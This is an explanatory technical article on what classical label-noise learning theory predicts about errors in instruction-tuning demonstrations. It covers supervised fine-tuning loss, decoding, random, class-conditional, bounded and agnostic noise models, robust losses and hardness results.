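# What label-noise theory predicts about flawed demonstrations in instruction tuning

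## What are instruction tuning, demonstrations and label noise?

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer takes a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and trains it further on example answers to questions and requests, called demonstrations, so that it responds to a request instead of extending it. People write some demonstrations and other language models write many of the rest, and both make mistakes. A demonstration may contain a false claim or an arithmetic error, or it may address only half of the request.

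Learning theorists call wrong answers in training data label noise, and they have studied it since the 1980s. Independent errors do far less damage than the same number of errors placed by an adversary, so how much noise a learner can tolerate depends heavily on how the errors arise. Whether these results apply to instruction tuning matters to developers with flawed demonstrations, who must decide whether to clean them or rely on later training to repair the damage.

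### Supervised fine-tuning on one example

The standard method of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to give high probability to the demonstrated answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model fresh from pretraining might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is plausible text. The demonstration supplies the answer the developer wants, "The capital of France is Paris."

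A program called a tokenizer first splits this answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Say there are seven: five words, then "Paris", then the full stop. At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The log loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token. Summed over the answer, it is

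$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the demonstration, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the demonstration before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $H$ is the horizon, the number of tokens in the answer. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict what users ask.

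Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7. That token adds −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, to the loss. The training program then calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and takes a small step that way. The step pushes the demonstrated token's score up in proportion to one minus its current probability, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. "Paris" gets an upward push of 0.3.

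Now suppose the demonstrator wrote "Lyon", to which the model gives a probability of 0.01. The loss at that token is about 4.6, and the push towards "Lyon" is 0.99, over three times as strong as the push towards "Paris" from the correct demonstration. The procedure does not distinguish the false answer from the true one, because "no term in its objective refers to the world" (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Log loss measures how well the model predicts the demonstrators' text, whether or not that text is true.

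Many demonstrations affect the same parameters, so no single training step determines what the model learns. If 100 demonstrators answer the question, and 90 write "Paris" and 10 write "Lyon", the loss at that position is lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. A model that fits the data perfectly therefore learns the errors too, at the same rate the demonstrators made them. Real datasets seldom repeat one prompt a hundred times, but something similar happens across related prompts. The network represents contexts with similar continuations in similar ways, so what it learns from one carries over to the others.

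### The second feedback stage

In most pipelines, SFT is followed by a feedback stage, in which the model writes answers and a person, a program or another model judges them. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3, set the pattern for this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations went into an SFT dataset of roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model-written answers to a further 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives a score to an answer to a prompt, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to adjust the SFT model towards answers with high scores, with a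 penalty for drifting too far from the original SFT model.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but that figure combines the effects of both stages. They preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained with SFT alone about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the second stage added. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues rightly considered that high for so complex a task, but the remaining disagreement means that a second feedback stage brings label noise of its own.

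Later pipelines have the same shape with more parts. Lambert describes Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models from 2024, whose makers used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, followed by about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Three kinds of feedback now dominate the second stage:

- With preference comparisons, a person or a model picks the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable.
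- With reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a program tests the outcome, for instance by running the code or comparing a final number with the known solution, and training favours answers that pass.
- With on-policy distillation, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains it for one training system, a student model writes an answer, a stronger teacher model computes how likely it would have been to choose each of those tokens, and training discourages the tokens that the student favoured more than the teacher did.

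In practical advice on SFT, Lambert writes that models can recover from "some noise" in the demonstrations if more training stages follow. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it helps explain why developers tolerate imperfect data. It doesn't specify how much noise or what kind, but learning theory has precise terms for both.

### The classical learning problem

The theory goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which gave a mathematical account of learning from examples. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates it with a new customs officer who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. The inputs are travellers, described by attributes such as hairstyle and nervousness. A true labelling rule, unknown to the officer, divides them into smugglers and everyone else. The officer has a class of $N$ candidate rules, one of which is the true rule.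 During a training period, travellers arrive at random and a thorough search reveals the label of each. The officer then picks a rule.

The error of the chosen rule is the probability that it disagrees with the true rule about the next traveller. The target error ε is the largest error the officer will accept. The failure probability δ is the acceptable risk of choosing a rule with a larger error, since even a careful learner can get an unrepresentative sample. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the officer wants to be 98% sure of getting a rule that is right about at least 80% of travellers.

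If all the labels are correct, it is enough for the officer to look at $m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$ travellers and pick any rule that agrees with every label. A bad rule, one with error above ε, agrees with a random example with probability below $1-\epsilon$, so it agrees with all $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m} = \delta/N$. There are fewer than $N$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all $m$ examples is below δ. For a thousand candidate rules, 55 travellers are enough, and for a million, 89.

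A noisy label differs from the one the true rule would give, for example because the searcher missed a hidden stash or somebody planted contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. The noise rate η is the probability that a label is noisy. Even one noisy label can defeat the method above, because the true rule disagrees with that example and the officer rejects the rule. A sensible officer would instead look for a rule that disagrees with few labels. How well that works depends on the pattern of the errors. The theory's noise models describe these patterns, which range from labels flipped independently at random to errors chosen by an adversary.

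Label noise can also make a rule's measured error differ from its real error. Suppose the searchers mislabel 100 of 1,000 travellers. The true rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, although its real error is zero. A rule that reproduced every label would have a measured error of zero but be wrong about 100 people. Testing on fresh travellers exposes a rule that has only memorised the records, but not one that has learned the searchers' mistakes, if the same searchers supply the new labels and go wrong in the same way.

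The counterpart in SFT is log loss on demonstrations held out from training. Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss began to rise after one pass through their data, but they trained for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept improving. Wrong demonstrations may not be the cause, since a model that became overconfident in one particular wording could show the same pattern. Still, the result suggests that held-out loss is not a reliable measure of quality.

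The value of η also depends on whether it is measured per answer or per token. In the Paris example, 10% of the answers are wrong, but each wrong answer has only one wrong token in seven, so the noise rate per token is about 1.4%.

### From learned probabilities to answers

Unlike the customs officer, who ends up with a rule, a trained language model only supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, decoding, turns them into text. The most direct procedure is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Most systems also let the developer set a temperature $T$, which divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, counts temperature sampling among the most common strategies. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out the main cases. At $T = 1$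 the learned probabilities stay as they are, and above 1 they become flatter. As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all of the probability moves to the most probable token, which amounts to greedy decoding, where that token is always chosen.

The choice of decoding method can hide label noise or magnify it. When the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, sampling at $T = 1$ produces the wrong city one time in ten, as the demonstrators did. With the same parameters, the error rate falls to about 1.2% at $T = 0.5$, rises to 25% at $T = 2$, and drops to zero under greedy decoding. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, so if 60 of the 100 demonstrators had written "Lyon", the model would give the wrong city every time and do worse than the people it imitates. A claim that fine-tuning tolerates some level of noise is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decoding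 method.

Even where the majority is right, greedy decoding can miss the answer that is most probable as a whole, because it picks one token at a time. And in open-ended writing, high probability does not guarantee high quality. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that the language models of the time produced bland or repetitive text when the decoder searched for the most likely continuation. Sampling from the full distribution caused a different problem, because it occasionally drew one of the many very improbable tokens. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Greedy decoding is a natural choice for a question with one short answer but may not suit a story.

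### Three gaps between the theory and fine-tuning

The customs officer's answer is a single bit, while a language model's answer may run to thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats text generation as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert who takes $H$ actions in a row. During training the model always continues from the demonstrator's text, but when it answers a user it continues from its own, including any mistakes it has already made. The classical problem has no equivalent of this.

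The classical problem also assumes one right label for each input. A request for a summary has many good answers, so two demonstrations can differ without either being wrong, and it becomes unclear what counts as a flipped label. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that maximising likelihood, or equivalently minimising log loss, can fail in this setting even when every demonstration is correct.

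Finally, the officer starts with only a list of candidate rules, whereas a language model has been trained on a good part of the internet before it sees its first demonstration. That text probably identifies Paris as the capital of France many thousands of times. How much SFT can then change is disputed. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in 2023, holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that words such as "knowledge" have no agreed definition in this debate, and that critics have attacked the hypothesis on this point. They argue that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a good deal more fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning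 teaches only format. Lambert, one of those critics, thinks the hypothesis is wrong for today's reasoning models, whose developers use a growing share of their computing power after pretraining.

If SFT teaches mainly form, a wrong fact in a well-formed answer may do little harm, because the model's knowledge comes from elsewhere, but if SFT also builds ability, wrong content should hurt. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to the first possibility. In its experiments, a model with about a billion parameters learned the form of an answer from minimal supervision that carried only form, and reinforcement learning afterwards improved the reasoning. The experiments used one small model on tasks where a program can check the result, and the paper only hypothesizes that the findings extend to larger models and other domains.

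## What does the theory predict when errors are random?

When label errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, a learner can recover the right rule even if nearly half of the labels are wrong. It needs more examples than it would with clean labels, and a method that relies on averages rather than on any single example. It is unclear whether SFT is such a method, because log loss lacks a property that some of the strongest guarantees require.

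### Independent flips

Random noise is the simplest noise model. Angluin and Laird describe it as a biased coin tossed after each search. The officer hears the traveller's true label with probability 1 − η and the opposite label with probability η. The bias is the same for every traveller, and the tosses are independent. The error rate η must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels contain no information about who is a smuggler.

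Take a candidate rule with true error $d$. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total probability of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,d.$$

As long as the label error rate η is below 1/2, a rule's expected disagreement with the noisy labels grows with its true error rate $d$. The true rule therefore has the lowest expected disagreement, and the other rules rank in the same order as they would with clean labels. At η = 0.2, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with 32%.

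The cost is a narrower gap. With clean labels those two rules would be 20 points apart, and with noise they are 12 points apart. In general a gap of ε shrinks to (1 − 2η)ε, and the number of examples needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with one over the square of the gap. Angluin and Laird's bound for $N$ candidate rules is

$$m = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

Noise multiplies the required sample size by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 at a noise rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. For a thousand candidate rules and the officer's earlier targets (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.02), this comes to roughly 900, 1,600 and 14,400 travellers. These figures are higher than necessary. Even at η = 0 the formula gives 576, although 55 travellers are enough when the labels are clean, and Laird soon found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum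 Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* later extends the result to many infinite classes of rules, with a sample size that still grows with 1/(1 − 2η)².

The officer doesn't have to know η in advance, since the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules estimates it. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules, such as "a smuggler has all of the following attributes", so no known method is fast in every case.

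### More than two labels

A language model chooses among many possible tokens or answers. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels, and an error is equally likely to produce any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. The right label then appears with probability 1 − η and each wrong one with probability η/(K − 1), so the right label remains the most common as long as

$$\eta < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

This limit on the error rate is 50% for two labels, 90% for ten, and 99.999% for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

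The last figure is unreliable in practice because real errors do not spread evenly over a vocabulary. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 demonstrators wrote "Paris" and the other 60 all wrote "Lyon", so "Lyon" was the most common answer. If those 60 had been split evenly among 20 wrong cities, each city would have appeared only three times, and "Paris" would have been the most common answer.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out how evenly errors must be spread across the labels. Where every input has one certain right label, that label only has to remain the most common one for each input. Where the right label is itself uncertain, only a perfectly even spread is safe for every possible dataset, because a slight bias can reverse the order of two labels that start out almost equally likely. In a simulation with ten classes of handwritten digits, a small network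 stayed nearly as accurate as it was with clean labels until the noise rate approached 90%, when its accuracy collapsed.

Below the limit, the amount of data needed depends on how far the right label leads the runner-up. When each input has one right label and errors spread evenly over the others, that lead is 1 − ηK/(K − 1), and Zhu and colleagues' bound implies that the sample size grows with the inverse square of the lead. For two labels this gives the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² again, and with a very large number of labels the factor approaches 1/(1 − η)². A noise rate of 0.4 therefore multiplies the data needed by 25 with two labels but by only about 2.8 with very many, because the errors are split among many wrong labels instead of all falling on one.

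### When the error rate depends on the right answer

Demonstrators may make one kind of mistake more often than its opposite. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studied class-conditional noise, in which the probability that a label is flipped depends on the true label but not on the input. With two labels, positive and negative, ρ₊ is the probability that a true positive is labeled negative, and ρ₋ is the probability that a true negative is labeled positive. These two noise rates must add up to less than 1.

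Suppose that, given everything the learner can see about an input, the true label is positive with probability $p$. The observed label is then positive with probability

$$q = (1-\rho_+)\,p + \rho_-(1-p) = \rho_- + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p.$$

The rule that best fits the noisy labels predicts "positive" when $q$ is above 1/2. Solving for $p$, this happens when

$$p > \frac{1/2-\rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

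If the two rates are equal, the right-hand side is 1/2 and the noise does no lasting harm. If they differ, the threshold moves, and the learned rule is wrong for every input whose $p$ lies between 1/2 and the new threshold.

Suppose some demonstrations need a safety warning, and the writers omit a needed warning 40% of the time but never add a needless one, so ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0. The threshold becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If 75% of prompts of a given kind need a warning, only 45% of their demonstrations contain one, and a model that always gives the more common response never includes it. If 90% need a warning, 54% of the demonstrations contain one, and the model includes it. If the writers omitted more than half of the needed warnings, the threshold would exceed 1, and the model would never give a warning, even where one is certainly needed.

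The overall noise rate can hide this problem. If one prompt in ten needs a warning and writers omit it 40% of the time, only 4% of all demonstrations are wrong. More data from the same writers would not help, because it would only make the model's estimate of $q$ more precise.

However, because $q$ rises steadily with $p$, the prompts that most need a warning are still those where the demonstrations most often contain one. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to telescope data, likewise notes that a learner can get the right scoring function directly from noisy labels, and only the decision threshold is hard to find. In the warning example, the correct policy is to include a warning whenever $q$ is above 0.3. A developer who knew the omission rate could calculate this threshold, or could reweight the loss to the same effect. But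 the developer can't infer the rate from the demonstrations without further assumptions, because a missing warning looks the same whether the writer forgot it or rightly judged it unnecessary.

### Which algorithms survive random noise?

The guarantee for random noise covers a learner that counts disagreements over the whole sample, but other sensible methods can fail. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, describes an algorithm that learns a rule in the form of a list of conditions that every positive example meets. It starts with all possible conditions and deletes any that a positive example violates. This works well with clean labels, but a single negative example mislabeled as positive can make the algorithm permanently delete conditions that belong in the rule.

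Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, showed how to make many learning algorithms robust to random noise. In his statistical query model, an algorithm sees no individual examples and can only request estimates of probabilities, such as the share of nervous travellers who are smugglers, each accurate to within a stated tolerance. Random noise at rate η changes a true share $P$ to η + (1 − 2η)$P$, so at η = 0.2 a recorded share of 32% means a true share of 20%. Kearns proved that any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from such queries can also be learned efficiently under random noise at any rate below 1/2. This result covered nearly every class that theorists then knew how to learn efficiently.

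SFT partly resembles these methods, because each training step usually averages over a batch of demonstrations. But it also uses individual examples, often several times each, and a large network can memorise them. Kearns's theorem therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that SFT tolerates random errors.

The main exception Kearns found is parity. The input is a string of $n$ bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in some secret subset of positions is odd or even. With clean labels the problem is easy, because each example is a linear equation about the secret subset, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the answer. With noisy labels, adding examples together during elimination also combines their errors. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000)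 shows that the sum of $s$ noisy labels is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. At a noise rate of η = 0.1, a sum of 20 labels is right only 50.6% of the time.

Their own algorithm limits the damage by adding fewer examples together, but its running time still grows as 2 to the power of roughly n/log n. Cryptographers have built schemes on the conjecture that noisy parity is hard. The difficulty is computational, since a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough to identify the secret subset by trying every possibility. Parity is an artificial problem that few instructions resemble, but it shows that a bound on the number of examples does not guarantee that a practical training procedure will find the right rule.

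### A weak point of log loss

It is hard to train a neural network by minimising the number of disagreements directly, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves that number unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute such as log loss, which may not share the count's tolerance of random errors.

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) shows that random label errors can make many boosting algorithms fail on data that one simple rule classifies perfectly. Boosting combines simple rules into a weighted vote, and these algorithms choose the weights by minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function. Long and Servedio built a dataset of four examples, all positive, with one far on the positive side of the simple rule's boundary. The rule gives that example a high score, so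 flipping even a small share of its labels adds a large loss. A tilted boundary then has a lower total loss, but it misclassifies two of the four examples. For any noise rate above zero and any loss function in a broad convex family, Long and Servedio could place the examples so that the resulting classifier is right only half the time.

The family includes the logistic function (*The perils of being unhinged*, 2021), which is log loss for two labels. The result would be bad for SFT if it carried over to large networks, but there is good reason to doubt that it does. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) traced the failure to the restriction to linear boundaries. On the same four examples, with the same kind of loss, more flexible models such as decision trees learn the right rule at any noise level. Long and Servedio had already noted that their construction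 relies on linearity. An unrestricted model can lower its confidence on each example separately, so it doesn't have to accept a larger error on one example to reduce the error on another.

For more than two labels, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a condition under which a loss tolerates noise whatever the model. Take one prediction, compute its loss against each of the $K$ possible labels in turn, and add up the results. The loss is symmetric if the sum is the same constant $C$ for every prediction. Under evenly spread noise, a model's expected loss on noisy labels is then

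$$R_\eta = \frac{C\eta}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)R,$$

where $R$ is its expected loss on clean labels. This has the same form as the disagreement identity. Below the limit of (K − 1)/K, whichever model has the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss.

Log loss does not meet the condition. The losses for two labels add up to 1.39 when the prediction is 50–50 and 4.62 when it is 99–1. Mean absolute error does meet the condition. It equals 2 − 2$u$ when the model gives the observed label a probability of $u$, so the losses add up to 2 for both predictions.

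The two losses differ in how strongly they push the model towards an improbable label. In the earlier example, log loss pushed the model towards the wrong answer "Lyon" with a strength of 0.99, against 0.3 for the correct "Paris". With mean absolute error, the pushes are about 0.02 and 0.42, so an improbable label has almost no effect. But a correct answer the model does not yet know is also improbable. Ghosh and colleagues warn that training with this loss is slow, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still gives this difficulty as the reason to look for alternatives.

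In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits with 60% of the labels flipped evenly, a network trained with log loss got 59% of clean test images right, and one trained with mean absolute error got 98%. Without noise, both exceeded 99%. The difference was smaller on news articles with 60% noise, where log loss got 79% and mean absolute error got 86%. With clean labels, log loss did better on the articles, at 91% against 87%.

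These results seem to conflict with the majority argument, since 60% noise is far below the limit of 90% for ten classes. With unlimited data, a flexible model would match the noisy label frequencies, as in the Paris example, and still rank the right label first. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) suggests that losses of this type are not robust to any amount of label noise. That is true of the probabilities, which shift with any noise, but the top answer need not change. With limited data, each image has a single label, and a large network can memorise that label instead of averaging it with the labels of similar images. Memorisation is the more likely explanation for the drop to 59%.

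Zhu and colleagues offer evidence for it. A large image network trained from scratch lost accuracy steadily as they flipped more labels. When they trained a linear classifier on features from a network that had learned without the noisy labels, accuracy hardly changed. This approach reached 95.7% accuracy on a standard ten-class image test even when human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the training images. SFT falls somewhere between the two set-ups. It starts from pretrained features, which should help, but it often updates all of the model's parameters, which leaves room to memorise errors.

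### Predictions for supervised fine-tuning

If errors in demonstrations are random and scattered, accuracy when sampling at a temperature of 1 should fall gradually as the noise rate rises. Greedy decoding should stay close to its accuracy with error-free demonstrations, then fail abruptly when some wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

Extra demonstrations should compensate for random errors. For a choice between two answers, the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate, suggests that matching 1,000 clean demonstrations takes about 1,600 with 10% errors, or 25,000 with 40% errors. Errors scattered over many wrong answers should require far fewer extra demonstrations. These estimates assume that the model pools evidence across similar prompts. If a fact appears in only one demonstration, no other labels can correct a mistake in it, so accuracy should fall first on rare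 facts.

Repeated passes over a small noisy dataset should do more harm than one pass over a large one with the same error rate, because repetition makes a model more likely to memorise the errors. The sixteen passes used for InstructGPT would be riskier with noisy demonstrations than with clean ones.

One-sided omissions should behave differently from scattered errors. If writers often leave out a warning, a caveat or a calculation step, and seldom add a needless one, more demonstrations of the same kind should not restore it. Greedy decoding should omit the element even more often than the writers did wherever it appears in fewer than half of the relevant demonstrations, while sampling should include it at the writers' reduced rate.

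## What changes when errors are bounded or adversarial?

Random noise has a single error rate, which determines how much extra data a learner needs. When the rate can vary between inputs, we can infer little about the outcome from the average, because the same share of wrong labels can do no lasting harm or leave a model with more mistakes than its training data had. Theorists have several noise models for errors like these. In bounded noise, the right label is still the more likely one for every input, while in nasty noise, an adversary inspects the whole dataset before corrupting it. In all of these models, the noise rate η refers to whole labels, not tokens.

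### Three arrangements of the same errors

Suppose a developer has 6,000 yes-or-no prompts, each with one label, and 600 of the labels are wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that all prompts on a topic have the same right answer, and that the model gives the majority label for the topic. A model that fit the label frequencies perfectly would do this under greedy decoding.

If the errors are spread evenly, about 10% of the labels on each topic are wrong, so the right answer has a large majority on every topic and the model makes no mistakes.

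If the 600 errors cover all 600 prompts on one topic, perhaps because the demonstrator relied on an outdated tax rule, the model learns the wrong answer for that topic and gets 10% of all prompts wrong.

If the 600 errors fall on a topic with 1,000 prompts, 60% of that topic's labels are wrong. The model fits the majority of those labels and gets all 1,000 prompts wrong, including the 400 that had correct labels. Its overall error rate is then 16.7%, although only 10% of the labels in the dataset are wrong.

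### Bounded noise

Massart and Nédélec (2006) analysed the condition now called Massart noise in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*. Under this condition, each input $x$ has its own flip probability η(x), which the learner does not know, but no flip probability exceeds a bound η below 1/2. Massart and Nédélec instead required the probability of the more likely label to exceed that of the other by at least $h$ at every input. This difference is 1 − 2η(x), so the two versions are equivalent when $h$ = 1 − 2η.

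Take a rule $t$, and let $f$ be the true rule. Where the two agree, they disagree with the labels equally often. Where they differ, $t$ disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η(x) and $f$ with probability η(x). Averaged over all inputs, the extra disagreement of $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-2\eta(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{t(x)\neq f(x)\}\big] \;\geq\; (1-2\eta)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the true error of $t$. The right-hand side is positive for every rule that makes mistakes, so the true rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels.

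The ranking of the other rules can change, however. Suppose rule A is wrong on 10% of inputs, all with clean labels, and rule B is wrong on 20% of inputs, where the flip probability is 45%. A's mistakes add 10 percentage points to its disagreement with the labels, while B's add only 2. B therefore matches the labels better, although it makes twice as many mistakes. This cannot happen under random noise. A learner that finds the best rule is unaffected, but one that finds only a good approximation may return B.

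Bounded noise also allows fast learning if computing time is unlimited. Massart and Nédélec measured the size of a class of rules by its VC dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With $n$ examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements has an expected extra disagreement of at most about $V/(nh)$, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. Without the bound on the noise, the best possible guarantee is of order $\sqrt{V/n}$. Halving the extra disagreement therefore takes about twice as much data under bounded noise and four times as much without the bound. Even if every label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, the extra disagreement shrinks at about the same rate as with clean labels, but with a larger constant.

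In the running example, 600 errors among 1,500 prompts would still count as bounded noise, because the local error rate would be 40%. The right answer would win, but that topic would need many more labels to make the majority reliable. At a local rate of 60%, the noise is no longer bounded, and extra labels make the wrong answer more likely to win.

### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may take far too long, so theorists also study what an algorithm can achieve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most of this work concerns halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold. For example, the customs officer could give points for nervousness, luggage and so on, and search anyone who scores above 50. A linear classifier on a network's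 features is also a halfspace.

Fast algorithms for learning halfspaces from clean labels are standard, and theorists have had one for random noise since the 1990s. Bounded noise was much harder. Robert Sloan posed the problem of learning with bounded noise in 1988 for a simpler class of rules, and for three decades nobody had a fast method that guaranteed even 49% error when the noise bound was 1%.

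Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found one that reaches error η + ε, measured against the noisy labels. When halfspaces have a margin, meaning that no input lies very close to the true boundary, the algorithm works as follows. It looks for a trial boundary with a low loss. An example on the wrong side, at distance $r$ from the boundary, adds (1 − λ)$r$ to the loss, and an example on the right side subtracts λ$r$, with λ set just above η. The expected loss at an input is then

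$$(\text{error rate at that input} - \lambda)\times(\text{distance from the boundary}).$$

The true boundary has an error rate of at most η at every input, so every term in its loss is negative. The lowest achievable loss must therefore be negative, which means the trial boundary has an error rate below λ on at least some inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that inputs beyond a certain distance from the trial boundary, taken together, have an error rate below λ. The algorithm classifies those inputs, sets them aside, and repeats the procedure on the rest. Its final rule is a list of halfspaces applied in turn. Inputs without a margin require some preprocessing.

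This guarantee is weak when errors are concentrated, because η is the highest local error rate, not the average. If the running example's errors are spread evenly, the highest rate is 10%, the true rule also disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the algorithm is close to optimal. If the errors instead fall on a quarter of the prompts at a local rate of 40%, the true rule still disagrees with only 10% of the labels, but the algorithm's rule is only guaranteed to disagree with at most 40%. A rule that met this guarantee could be wrong on half of all prompts.

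The repeated rounds are necessary because a single round of loss minimisation can fail badly. For any decreasing convex loss, including log loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues constructed a dataset with noise bound η and margin γ, with all inputs within distance 1 of the centre, on which the halfspace that minimises the loss misclassifies at least η/(8γ) of the examples, up to a maximum of half. With a noise bound of 10% and a margin of 0.025, it misclassifies half. Under random noise, a convex loss tuned to the noise rate does learn halfspaces with a margin, because the effect of the noise on each label is predictable. The bounded-noise construction, like Long and Servedio's, applies only to linear boundaries.

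*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) later closed the gap in data requirements. Its algorithm reaches error η + ε with about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, which matches the best fast methods for random noise. The previous best was the smaller of 1/(γ⁴ε³) and 1/(γ³ε⁵). With γ and ε both at 0.1, the requirement falls from ten million examples to ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm adjusts the boundary after each example and gives more weight to examples near it. The subtitle, "Massart is No Harder than Random", refers to this sample size. The error is still measured against the highest local rate, and the algorithm does not reach the lower error of the true rule.

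### The agnostic model

The agnostic model drops the assumption that the right label is more likely than the wrong one. The examples are still independent draws, but their labels may depend on the inputs in any way, and the learner's class may not contain a true rule. The learner therefore aims for an error close to OPT, the error of the best rule in the class. With enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels achieves an error of at most OPT + ε.

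That guarantee measures error against the labels, so a learner can meet it with the wrong rule. In the arrangement with 60% errors on a sixth of the prompts, the true rule disagrees with 600 labels, or 10%. A rule that differs only by giving the opposite answer on the affected topic disagrees with the topic's 400 correct labels, or 6.7%. An agnostic learner with both rules in its class picks the wrong one, and testing on fresh labels from the same source would also favor it. A learner whose class could not treat the topic separately would keep the true rule. Flexibility can protect a learner from random noise, as it does in Long and Servedio's example, but it lets the learner reproduce errors that are concentrated on a topic.

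*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) distinguishes error against the corrupted labels from error against the original rule. If an adversary changes a share η of the labels, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels after the change has an error of about η against the corrupted labels, which is the best possible. Its error against the original rule can reach 2η. A test on held-out demonstrations measures error against the corrupted labels.

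### What the hardness results assume

Several results explain why fast algorithms for halfspaces have not done better. They rest on different assumptions.

Two hardness proofs use Kearns's statistical query model, in which the algorithm receives only approximate averages over the data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that no fast statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of η, even when the best halfspace has almost no error. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, tightened the limit to η itself. This limit holds even if the overwhelming majority of inputs have no noise and the rest have a flip probability of exactly η. Both proofs avoid unproven assumptions, but they cover only statistical query algorithms.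 The main known technique outside the model is Gaussian elimination, which solves noiseless parity.

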